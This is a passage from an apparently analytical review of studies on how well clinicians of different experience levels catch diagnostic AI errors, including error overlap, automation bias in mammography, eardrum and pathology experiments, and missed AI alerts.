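Much of the gain from experience may come early. *Quality of care associated with number of cases seen* tested 263 trainee physicians in Japan on written cases. Their scores rose quickly over the first 100 to 200 patients seen, then levelled off. *Perceptions of Clinical Experience and Scientific Evidence in Medical Decision Making* cites evidence that patients of hospital physicians in their first year die more often than patients of those with over two years' experience. It also cites evidence that patients of physicians under 40 die less often than patients of older physicians. A hospital therefore has good reason not to leave checking AI diagnoses to a beginner, but much less reason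 to assume that a physician with thirty years in practice will do it better than one with ten.

### Doctors often can't tell when they are wrong

A clinician who knows that a case is beyond them can order a test or call a colleague. In 2013, Meyer and colleagues gave 118 general internists in the United States four written cases, two easier and two harder. The internists got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests.

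Two hard cases are a small sample, and with so few correct answers they must have been very hard. But later studies of less experienced doctors had similar results. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, interns were right on 65% of easy cases and 40% of difficult ones. Differences in confidence accounted for 18% of the variation in accuracy on the easy cases and only 2% on the difficult ones. Feedback improved the match between confidence and accuracy only on the easy cases. The residents in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* wanted to consult further resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance.

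*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, a dermatology study, offers the explanation that judging whether a diagnosis is right seems to take the same knowledge as making it. A physician who has never learned what a rare disease looks like can't recognize it in a patient, and so has no particular reason to feel unsure.

Experience may raise confidence faster than accuracy. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a 2025 study of facial melanoma, participants with under a year of experience most often rated a lesion as difficult and themselves as not confident. Every group with more experience most often chose "easy" and "confident". Accuracy didn't appear to track confidence, but it did roughly track how difficult participants found the case.

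### Errors that come with experience

Fast recognition is risky when the first script is wrong. The physician may stop considering alternatives too early, an error called premature closure, which *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* links to overconfidence. In the woman's case, the physician would settle on gastritis and never ask about the stairs. In *Implementing high-value, cost-conscious care*, an interview study in Ireland, doctors described experience as a "double-edged sword", and one senior doctor said that the ease it brings "may come at a cost for a minority".

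Doctors can also give too much weight to recent or memorable cases, which psychologists call availability bias. A physician who has seen six patients with a stomach virus that evening may too readily diagnose the next patient with it. *Impact of a structured case report on self-reported responses* suggests that senior doctors are less prone to this, even though they have more memories to draw on. In this randomised survey, reading a single case report changed junior physicians' answers about simulated emergencies in every clinical area. Among physicians with more than 15 years' experience, none of the 25 comparisons showed a significant change. The analysis was exploratory, and reading about a patient is a weaker experience than losing one, but having seen many patients may reduce the effect of any single case.

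Telling doctors to slow down does not reliably prevent diagnostic errors. Sánchez reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as biases do, and that training aimed only at biases has had inconsistent results. In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015) let doctors decide whether to reconsider a diagnosis and concluded that a second look is not enough.

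### Specialists and the subtle collapsed lung

An experiment shows how much experienced doctors can miss on hard images. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, gave 20 chest X-rays to 231 emergency department doctors in Türkiye. Ten of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, which was subtle in five of them. The doctors first read each X-ray unaided, then saw it with the AI's marking and said whether they would order a CT scan, which shows a pneumothorax more reliably.

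The unaided results did not improve steadily with seniority. In this table, an answer of "not sure" counts as wrong.

| Time in practice | Doctors | Pneumothorax recognised | Absence of pneumothorax recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent graduate | 99 | 68.3% | 83.2% |
| 1–3 years | 41 | 68.5% | 74.9% |
| 4–10 years | 52 | 85.0% | 88.5% |
| Over 10 years | 39 | 78.5% | 94.6% |

The most senior doctors raised the fewest false alarms, but they recognised fewer collapsed lungs than colleagues with 4 to 10 years in practice. The groups are small, so this second difference may be due to chance.

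Cırıl and colleagues conclude that experience is not a "sufficient safeguard". They base this on emergency medicine specialists' intention to order a CT scan for a subtle pneumothorax, which rose from 12.5% to 55.1% after the specialists saw the AI's marking. This rise does not measure accuracy, and it probably exaggerates the AI's effect. Before the marking, the researchers counted a doctor as wanting a scan only if the doctor answered "not sure". A specialist who spotted the pneumothorax at once and would have ordered a scan anyway would therefore appear to have been swayed by the AI. In addition, 30.2% of all the doctors' answers were inconsistent with their earlier ones. Excluding those answers reduces the rise for subtle cases across all doctors from 35.2 percentage points to 18.6.

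The specialists' first answers are better evidence for the same conclusion. On the subtle X-rays, they recognised the pneumothorax 62.6% of the time, were unsure enough to want a scan 12.5% of the time, and said there was no pneumothorax in the remaining quarter. General practitioners said there was none in a third of their answers, so specialist training helped, but not greatly. After the AI's marking, the specialists recognised the pneumothorax or chose to order a scan in 92.1% of cases, up from 75.1%.

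The AI was right on every X-ray, so the experiment shows an AI catching what doctors missed. It can't show how experienced doctors respond when the AI is wrong.

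## Do clinicians and AI make mistakes on the same patients?

Clinicians and AI make mistakes on some of the same patients, and the more their mistakes coincide, the fewer AI errors a clinician can catch. If the physician treating the 79-year-old woman would have diagnosed gastritis without the AI, they are unlikely to object when it lists gastritis first.

A second diagnostician helps only when the first is wrong and the second is right. Suppose a clinician and an AI each diagnose 90% of patients correctly. If they misdiagnose the same 10%, pairing them gains nothing. If they never misdiagnose the same patient, at least one of them is right about every patient, but when they disagree, someone still has to work out which one.

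### The double-fault rate

The double-fault rate is the share of cases that both the AI and the unaided clinician get wrong. If their errors are independent, meaning that an AI error on a patient doesn't make a clinician error on that patient more or less likely, the double-fault rate is the product of their error rates.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, illustrate this with an invented audit of 1,000 cases:

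| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| **Total** | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinician is wrong on 9.5% of cases and the AI on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%, of cases, which is about seven patients. In the audit, both are wrong on 15 patients, or 1.5%, which is 2.1 times as many. Because 15 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 2.5%, but even the low end is above 0.71%.

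The table also gives a rough upper limit on the catch rate. The AI is wrong on 75 patients, and the clinician alone would have diagnosed 60 of them correctly, or 80%. With independent errors, the figure would have been 90.5%. So a clinician could still catch most of the AI's errors even when errors overlap at twice the chance rate. The limit is rough because a wrong AI answer can occasionally point the clinician to the right diagnosis, as when the AI ranks gastritis first but lists heart attack fifth. More often, the catch rate will fall below the limit, because a clinician who sees the AI's answer may abandon a correct diagnosis.

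### Why some patients defeat both

Clinicians and AI probably fail in different ways, partly because a physician's fatigue doesn't affect the model. Amoei and colleagues point out that physicians report more major errors when they are tired or burnt out, whereas language models sometimes invent facts.

But different causes of error do not guarantee independent errors. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 versions of a program that different people had written independently. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had explained a year earlier that some inputs are harder than others, so even systems with different designs will tend to fail on the harder ones.

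The same thing can happen with patients. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 900 have typical presentations and 100 have unusual ones. The AI misdiagnoses 3% of the typical cases and 30% of the unusual ones, the clinician misdiagnoses 5% and 40%, and their errors are independent within each group. They will then both be wrong on about one typical patient (900 × 0.03 × 0.05) and 12 unusual ones (100 × 0.3 × 0.4), or 13 in all. Multiplying their overall error rates, 5.7% and 8.5%, would predict only about five. The excess comes entirely from unusual cases being harder for both.

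Shared rules of thumb can add to this. Amoei and colleagues note that a language model trained largely on text written by people may absorb the ones that mislead clinicians. If most descriptions of heart attacks begin with chest pain, both the physician and the model may have learned to treat it as the usual sign.

### When checking lowers the error rate

Checking can also add errors, through wrongful overrides. If *p* is the AI's error rate, and *c* and *w* are again the catch rate and the rate of wrongful overrides, checking lowers the number of errors only if

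*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *w*.

The left side is the share of patients whose diagnosis the clinician corrects, and the right side is the share whose diagnosis the clinician changes from right to wrong. The next table applies this comparison to the same 1,000 invented patients, using invented catch and override rates.

| | 900 typical cases | 100 unusual cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors before checking | 27 (3%) | 30 (30%) |
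| Errors the clinician catches | 13.5 (*c* = 50%) | 12 (*c* = 40%) |
| Right answers the clinician spoils | 17.5 (*w* = 2%) | 7 (*w* = 10%) |
| Errors after checking | about 31 | 25 |

The clinician has a higher catch rate and a lower override rate on the typical cases than on the unusual ones, but still makes the results for typical patients slightly worse. The AI gets 873 of these patients right and 27 wrong, so even a 2% override rate makes more diagnoses wrong than the clinician can correct. On the unusual cases, the clinician checks less accurately but improves the results somewhat, because there are many more errors to find.

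Rearranging the inequality shows that checking reduces errors only when the AI's error rate is above *w* ÷ (*c* + *w*). This threshold is 3.8% for the typical cases and 20% for the unusual ones. A check can therefore stop being useful when the AI improves. If a new version of the AI got only 15 of the 100 unusual cases wrong and the clinician's two rates stayed the same, checking would raise the number of errors from 15 to 17.5.

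Checking therefore reduces errors where the AI is weak, provided the hospital can recognise those cases. Errors fall from 57 to 56 if the clinician checks all 1,000 patients, and to 52 if the clinician checks only the unusual cases. If the hospital recognises only 60 of the 100 unusual cases and sends just those to the clinician, 54 errors remain. Recognising unusual cases may be difficult because AI confidence scores are often high on them, and doctors' confidence is only slightly lower on the cases they get wrong.

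These totals count all errors equally, though some are more harmful than others. Some of the 17 or so spoiled diagnoses may lead to nothing worse than an unnecessary troponin test, while one of the 13 or so caught errors may be a missed heart attack. A hospital could reasonably accept a few more errors in typical cases if the errors it avoids are more dangerous.

### Overlap in written cases

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) measured how much physicians' and AI's mistakes overlapped on 2,133 short written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors submit and solve cases. The study compared 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians with lists from five language models, including GPT-4.

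Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from the AI's list in 34% to 54% of cases. Individual physicians listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, usually in first place. Physicians listed the right diagnosis in 51% of cases overall, so they did worse than usual on the patients the models missed.

These figures imply a double-fault rate of about 24% for the most accurate model and 34% for the least accurate. If the errors had been independent, the rates would have been 17% and 26%, so the overlap was about 1.3 to 1.4 times what chance would produce. This ratio can't be compared directly with the 2.1 in the invented audit, because when physicians miss almost half of all cases, it cannot go much above 2 even if every AI error is also a physician's error.

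The figures also imply that physicians got right a smaller share of the cases the best model missed (about 30%) than of those the worst model missed (about 38%). A likely reason is that a better model solves more of the easier cases, so the ones it misses tend to be hard for physicians too. If the pattern holds for newer models, clinicians will catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as the AI improves, even if their own skill doesn't decline.

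Two language models that were both wrong also put the same diagnosis first more often than a physician and a model that were both wrong. When a physician and an AI give different wrong answers, their disagreement can prompt someone to look again. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong on general test questions, and that more accurate models do so more. One pair of models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. A hospital that uses a second language model to check the first may therefore get less protection than the models' accuracy would suggest.

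Zöller and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. More importantly for unusual presentations, the platform's editors may have chosen cases for their educational value, which the researchers say could have excluded very difficult or rare ones.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller comparison using current models. Eight physicians and five AI systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were given 150 invented primary-care cases in Polish. They had to question a simulated patient instead of reading a finished description. In eight cases, all five AI systems put a wrong diagnosis first, and in seven of those, so did every physician who saw the case. Only one or two physicians saw each case, and physicians were wrong 43% of the time overall, so chance alone would predict about three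 such cases out of the eight.

The overlap in seven of eight cases suggests that the hardest cases for AI are also very hard for physicians. But eight cases is a very small sample, and the study comes from the company behind Doctorina, one of the five systems. When every AI system and every physician disagrees with the official answer to an invented case, another possible explanation is that the answer is wrong or the case is ambiguous.

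### Overlap in scans

In breast screening, mammograms that are hard for radiologists are also somewhat harder for AI. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) studied 729 cancers from an Australian programme in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Each woman had an earlier mammogram that both radiologists had passed as normal. Experts who reviewed these earlier images judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible but missed.

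Two AI models detected 83.0% and 79.8% of the cancers that radiologists had missed, compared with 89.5% and 87.3% of the others. They therefore failed about 1.6 times as often on the missed cancers, but still found about four in five of them. The models also did worse when two experts disagreed about where the cancer was on the image. The better model detected 95.5% of cancers when the experts' markings matched almost perfectly and 90.8% when they matched poorly.

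Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) found a stronger overlap in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. They used 114,229 mammograms, 864 of them from women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year, to simulate a workflow in which an AI model called Mirai removes low-risk mammograms before a radiologist sees them. At one cut-off, Mirai would have removed 223 of those 864. The radiologists, who had read all the mammograms without this sorting, had missed 148. Both missed 82, compared with about 38 expected if their errors were independent. This is again about 2.1 times the chance rate, this time with real patients.

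Radiologists had caught 90% of the cancers that Mirai would have kept in the queue but only 63% of those it would have removed. At a much more cautious cut-off, Mirai would have removed only 49 cancers, and radiologists had caught 61% of those.

Two features of the study make the overlap hard to interpret. Mirai estimates a woman's risk of cancer over the coming year, and the first cut-off removes about three-quarters of all mammograms, so a cancer it removes isn't quite the same as one missed by a detection model. The radiologists' misses were cancers found within a year of a mammogram they had cleared. Some of these may not have been visible on the image, in which case neither a radiologist nor an AI could have seen them. Such cancers count as misses by both without showing that the two share a weakness.

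Other evidence suggests that AI and radiologists have different weaknesses. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 breast cancers on which an AI tool and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The 15 cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, and the 11 that radiologists missed had a median size of 21 mm. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a pilot study of 30 mammograms, found seven images on which the AI did badly and six that most radiologists got wrong, with only one image in both groups. If the errors were independent, the expected overlap would be 1.4 images, so the result fits independent errors, but with only 30 images it would also fit a fair amount of overlap.

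Because of how they establish the right answer, some studies can't detect cases that the clinicians and the AI all missed. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three AI tools read 3,902 scans for bleeding in the skull. Of the 176 haemorrhages identified, both radiologists missed eight that at least one tool found, which is good evidence that radiologists and AI make different errors. But the researchers reviewed only the 385 scans that at least one radiologist or tool had flagged. A haemorrhage that all five missed would have been counted as a normal scan. This is a serious gap for unusual presentations, which clinicians and AI are both most likely to miss.

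### Which unusual cases are likely to defeat both?

Amoei and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody has published the four-way table for unaided clinicians and a fixed version of a language model on a hospital's own cases. A hospital would need a separate table to study unusual presentations, because the overall rate at which both are wrong mostly reflects typical patients. Whether clinicians and AI make mistakes on the same unusual cases probably also depends on why those cases are unusual.

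Clinicians' and AI's mistakes should overlap least when a patient or image is unlike the AI's training data but familiar to the clinician. The unusual anatomy that Mayer and colleagues showed to AI models is a fair example. The medical students did so much better than the models that they must have been right on many of the images the models got wrong.

Clinicians may be worse than AI at diagnosing rare diseases. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested physicians and an AI system called PULSE on 82 real cases of hormone disorders. Early-career specialists did worse as the diseases became rarer, and were right only 25.6% of the time on diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000. PULSE showed no statistically significant decline.

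The researchers describe PULSE as relatively insensitive to rarity, but 82 cases are too few to establish this. With each step towards rarer diseases, the estimated odds of a right answer fell by 22% for PULSE and 31% for the early-career specialists. The test could easily have missed a real decline in PULSE's accuracy because PULSE gave only 82 answers, while the specialists gave several hundred between them. The specialists' score is more informative about the safeguard. A doctor who recognises a quarter of the rarest diseases could catch only about a quarter of PULSE's errors on them if the doctor's errors were independent of PULSE's, and fewer if both tended to miss the same cases. The one senior specialist in the study did much better on these diseases and would have been a more useful check.

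The evidence is thinnest for common diseases with atypical signs, such as the woman's heart attack. Shikino and colleagues found that ChatGPT did worse as cases became more atypical, but calculating a double-fault rate also requires unaided physicians' answers on the same cases. The physician and the model may miss the same patients if both rely on the textbook picture of a heart attack, but the physician could catch some cases the model misses, since he or she may have treated patients like this woman before and can examine her.

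## Are experienced clinicians better at catching an AI's errors?

Experienced clinicians catch more of an AI's wrong suggestions than beginners do. But in the two experiments that compare them most directly, even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. There is much less evidence that experience helps when the AI fails to raise an alert.

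### Wrong ratings on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

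| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many of the AI's wrong mammogram ratings as beginners did. The very experienced group had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Thomas Dratsch told RSNA that he had expected wrong ratings to sway less experienced readers but was surprised that they affected highly experienced ones too.

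The moderately experienced group did only slightly better than the beginners. This is a little odd, because studies suggest that much of the improvement in doctors' unaided performance comes early in their experience. Resisting a wrong suggestion may take longer to learn than reading a mammogram. But the most experienced group had only five radiologists, so one or two unusually skilful or stubborn people could also explain the gap between that group and the others.

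When the AI was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A department with a reliable AI might therefore see little difference between its junior and senior radiologists until the AI made a mistake.

When the AI's rating was too high, the more experienced radiologists were clearly less swayed by it. On the researchers' measure of bias towards the AI, the inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2. An overly high rating can lead to unnecessary tests, but a cancer can go untreated if the rating is too low.

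The catch rates would probably be different in a real clinic. Sánchez points out that an AI that is wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms is far less accurate than those in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. It is unclear whether the real rates would be higher or lower. Frequent errors could have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work, where a good AI might go days without an obvious mistake, but they may also have taken less care than they would with a real patient.

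The problem may also have little to do with AI itself. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Knowing the answer and keeping it

Experienced clinicians may do better when the AI is wrong because they are more likely to know the right answer before they see the AI's, or because they are more likely to stick with it afterwards. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study saw an AI suggestion with every mammogram, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

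Take only the cases that the AI gets wrong. Let *u* be the share that the clinician would get right unaided, *k* the share of those right answers that the clinician keeps after seeing the AI's wrong one, and *g* the share of the clinician's own wrong answers that he or she corrects anyway. The catch rate is then

*c* = *u* × *k* + (1 − *u*) × *g*.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) provides enough data to work out all three. The researchers showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 general practitioners, trainees in general practice and medical students in Sweden. Seven eardrums were normal, seven had an acute infection, and seven had fluid behind them but no acute infection. The participants diagnosed all the photographs unaided, then diagnosed them again in a new order with probabilities they believed came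 from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities to favour the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

| Experience | Participants | Correct on the three photographs, unaided | Correct after the AI's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 78 | 40% | 24% |
| 6–10 years | 74 | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 56% | 36% |

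The participants made 777 diagnoses of the three photographs. Unaided, they got 322 (41%) right. After seeing the AI's wrong suggestion, they kept 148 of those right answers (46%) and corrected 44 of their 455 wrong ones (10%). They therefore caught the AI's error in 192 of the 777 diagnoses, or about 25%.

Some participants would have changed their minds without any AI. On the 18 photographs where the AI was right, participants gave up 9% of their right answers even though the AI agreed with them. On the three where it was wrong, they gave up 54%. The wrong suggestions probably account for most of that 54%, but perhaps not for all of the difference, because these three photographs were harder and people may waver more on hard cases.

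The most experienced doctors caught twice as many errors as the students, but they were also much more accurate to begin with. The AI's wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 20 percentage points, a slightly larger drop than in any other group.

Hedman and colleagues nevertheless write that the most experienced doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". They base this on an index of automation bias, taking a value above 1 to mean that the AI misleads people. The index was 1.4 for the students and 0.9 for the most experienced doctors. The overall value, 1.2, matches the number of right answers that participants gave up divided by the number they kept (174 ÷ 148). If the index is that ratio, the most experienced doctors gave up about nine right answers for every ten they kept, so the AI often misled them too.

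The index implies that the experienced doctors still kept more of their right answers than the students did, about 53% compared with about 42%. If the students had matched the experienced doctors' unaided accuracy on these photographs but responded to the AI no differently than before, their catch rate would have risen from 17% to about 25%. So a little under half of the gap in catch rates comes from the experienced doctors knowing more to begin with, and the rest from how the two groups responded to the AI.

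These figures are rough because they come from three photographs and, in the most experienced group, 34 doctors. Hedman and colleagues measured experience by years of clinical work, which may not track how many eardrums a doctor has examined.

The participants seem to have sensed that the three photographs were difficult. Their confidence in their unaided answers averaged 3.2 out of 6, compared with 4.0 on the others. Sensing the difficulty didn't protect them from the AI's errors, and it may have made them more willing to defer, because deferring to an adviser is reasonable when you are unsure and have no sign that the adviser is wrong.

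### Following the AI part of the way

A clinician can also be misled without accepting the AI's answer outright. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Just over half of the participants had more than 15 years' experience. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The participants first judged 20 images without AI. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with estimates from a working AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of them and made substantial errors on the rest.

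To measure how far each person moved towards the AI, the researchers used

reliance = distance moved ÷ (distance moved + distance still left to the AI's estimate).

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40%, and settles on 30%. The pathologist has moved 10 points and is still 10 points from the AI's estimate, so the reliance is 0.5. The average in the experiment was 0.51, so participants typically ended up about halfway between their first estimate and the AI's.

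Moving halfway can be enough to cause an error. The researchers counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires. If the true figure in the example was 20%, the pathologist has changed a right answer to a wrong one, and an unsuitable sample now looks suitable for the test.

The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. When participants had no time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But in 67 of the 560 assessments, a participant moved their estimate across the 25% line to agree with the AI. Of those changes, 29 corrected a wrong answer and 38 turned a right answer into a wrong one. The 38 harmful changes make up about 7% of all assessments, similar to the 6% to 11% that Rosbach and colleagues cite from an older review of decision software in other specialties.

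More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four experience bands, from under 5 years to over 15. That implies a difference of about 0.18 between the lowest and highest bands, although only two people were in the lowest. This is weaker evidence that experience protects against AI errors than it seems, because the measure includes reliance on good advice as well as bad. Someone who ignored the AI completely would have a reliance of zero and would gain nothing when it was right.

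Time pressure also increased reliance. The participants judged half the images against a ten-second countdown. The AI turned a right answer into a wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it.

### When the AI is rarely wrong

The risk looks much smaller with a more accurate AI. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 lung cases with and without their AI model, four weeks apart (*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*). The pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% with the AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 of those a pathologist who had been right without the AI then adopted its mistake.

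Twelve out of 120 can't be compared directly with the eardrum experiment, in which participants gave up 54% of their right answers, because the 120 readings include those that the pathologist would have got wrong even without the AI. If the pathologists knew the right answer in half of the readings, they gave it up to follow the AI in 12 of 60, or 20%. That would still be better than the eardrum result. The difference might be due to the pathologists' skill, or to their having more evidence to check than a single photograph.

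The four junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points from the AI and the four senior ones gained 4.4. These gains mostly reflect how many of the pathologists' own errors the AI corrected, so they don't establish that AI is safer in junior hands. They give little information about who caught the AI's errors, because the AI was right in about 98% of readings. Each pathologist read every case, so the 120 readings come from only about 15 cases.

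This safeguard is generally hard to study because a good AI makes few mistakes. Researchers need a very large number of cases or have to plant errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did. Planting errors gives clearer numbers but makes the AI less realistic.

### Patient records and conversations

Experience may matter differently when clinicians have to judge from a history rather than an image. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians and medical trainees to read records of real children and decide whether to refer them for an autism evaluation. Each person read two records with an AI tool and two without. The tool underlined behaviours that matched the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggested a diagnosis. It was wrong about two of the eight children in the study.

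When the tool was wrong, trainees made none of their four decisions correctly, while clinicians who had finished their medical training made four of six correctly. Trainees did better when the tool was right, with 11 of 16 decisions correct compared with 9 of 16 for the trained clinicians.

The researchers conclude that expertise suppresses automation bias but can lead clinicians to dismiss valid suggestions. Both claims may be true, but ten decisions made when the AI was wrong are far too few to establish the first. The trained clinicians did slightly better when the AI was wrong than when it was right, which suggests that chance and the choice of children greatly affected the results. The study also compares people who had completed their training with those who had not, so it can't show whether a clinician with 20 years in practice does better than one with five.

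Leroy and colleagues also cite a wound care study with a similar result. Certified training and a physician's level of experience made clinicians less likely to agree with an AI that was wrong, but did not eliminate the problem.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used a more realistic task and a better control. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 of the 260 consultations, the physician could see an AI's diagnostic suggestions during the conversation. In the other 120, the AI produced suggestions but did not show them.

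The hidden suggestions give an estimate of how often a physician and the AI would make the same mistake independently. Physicians could see the AI's main suggestion in 51 of the consultations where it was wrong, and their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of those (57%). They couldn't see the wrong suggestion in another 47, and their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 (40%).

Most of the agreement with wrong suggestions would probably have happened without the AI. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and after adjustment it could plausibly be anything from 3 points in the AI's favour to 37 points against it. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether seeing the suggestions misled the physicians at all.

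Overall, the physicians had the right diagnosis among their first three in an estimated 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. The gain was largest, at about 35 percentage points, for the quarter of physicians who were least accurate without the AI, while the most accurate quarter showed no clear change.

Some of that pattern may be a statistical artefact. The researchers judged each physician's ability from a handful of unaided consultations in the same experiment, so a physician who was unlucky in those would seem weak and then seem to improve with the AI. The comparison is also based on measured ability rather than experience. Because it covers all the consultations, including those where the AI was right, it doesn't show whether the better physicians rejected more of the AI's errors. The tool's maker is one of the companies named on the paper, which is another reason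 to want an independent repeat.

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of who benefits from AI, examined 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who gained from the AI, and radiologists with lower unaided accuracy did not consistently gain more. The AI's errors mattered more than these traits, and they made the radiologists less accurate.

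This finding is compatible with that of Dratsch and colleagues. Experience can help clinicians catch more of an AI's errors and still be a poor guide to who benefits overall from using it, because experienced clinicians also make fewer errors for the AI to correct. But the finding is a reason not to rely on seniority alone when choosing who checks an AI.

### When the AI raises no alert

All the errors so far were suggestions that a clinician could see and reject. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, of what happens when the AI misses a cancer. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they examined them again with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas, while cameras tracked their eyes. The AI had missed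 the cancer in 14 of the mammograms.

Reading alone, the median reader detected 71% of those 14 cancers (ten). With the AI, the median fell to 39% (five or six), even though the images were the same and the AI's output contained no false statement about any particular spot.

The readers kept at most a little over half of the detections they would have made alone, close to the 46% of right answers that participants kept in the eardrum experiment. The similarity suggests that a missing mark can do as much damage as a wrong diagnosis on the screen, but this is weak evidence because the two studies are so different.

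The eye-tracking data suggest that the readers searched these mammograms less thoroughly. When the AI had missed a cancer, they fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without the AI, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. According to Sánchez, their gaze changed only when the AI's prompts were incorrect.

These differences are very small compared with the fall in detection. Averages across a whole mammogram also can't show whether a reader never looked at a missed cancer, or looked at it and judged it harmless because the AI hadn't marked it. The second explanation would fit the data better, since a reader who looks only slightly less should not miss so many more cancers. If it is correct, telling readers to search more carefully might not help much.

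The readers were much better at rejecting false marks. The AI had marked something suspicious in 14 mammograms where there was no cancer. The median reader correctly passed 21% of these when reading alone and 39% with the AI. In one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did so with the AI, even though it had put three marks on the image. Those marks had low scores (35%, 35% and 10%), which may have reassured the readers.

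This seems to conflict with the study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists often accepted ratings that were too high. One likely reason for the difference is that a mark is easier to check than a rating. A reader can look at the marked spot and decide that it is normal tissue, while a rating is already a conclusion. Sánchez makes a similar argument about why AI helps more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis. A missing mark is the hardest to check, because nothing shows the reader where to look.

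Another possible explanation for both results is that the AI made readers more cautious about suspecting cancer in general. Forty of the 60 mammograms contained a cancer, and readers working alone were very ready to suspect one, so they raised many false alarms. Greater caution would lead them to miss more of the unmarked cancers and raise fewer false alarms. This shift may explain some of the fall from 71% to 39%, and it would probably be smaller in ordinary screening, where very few women have cancer.

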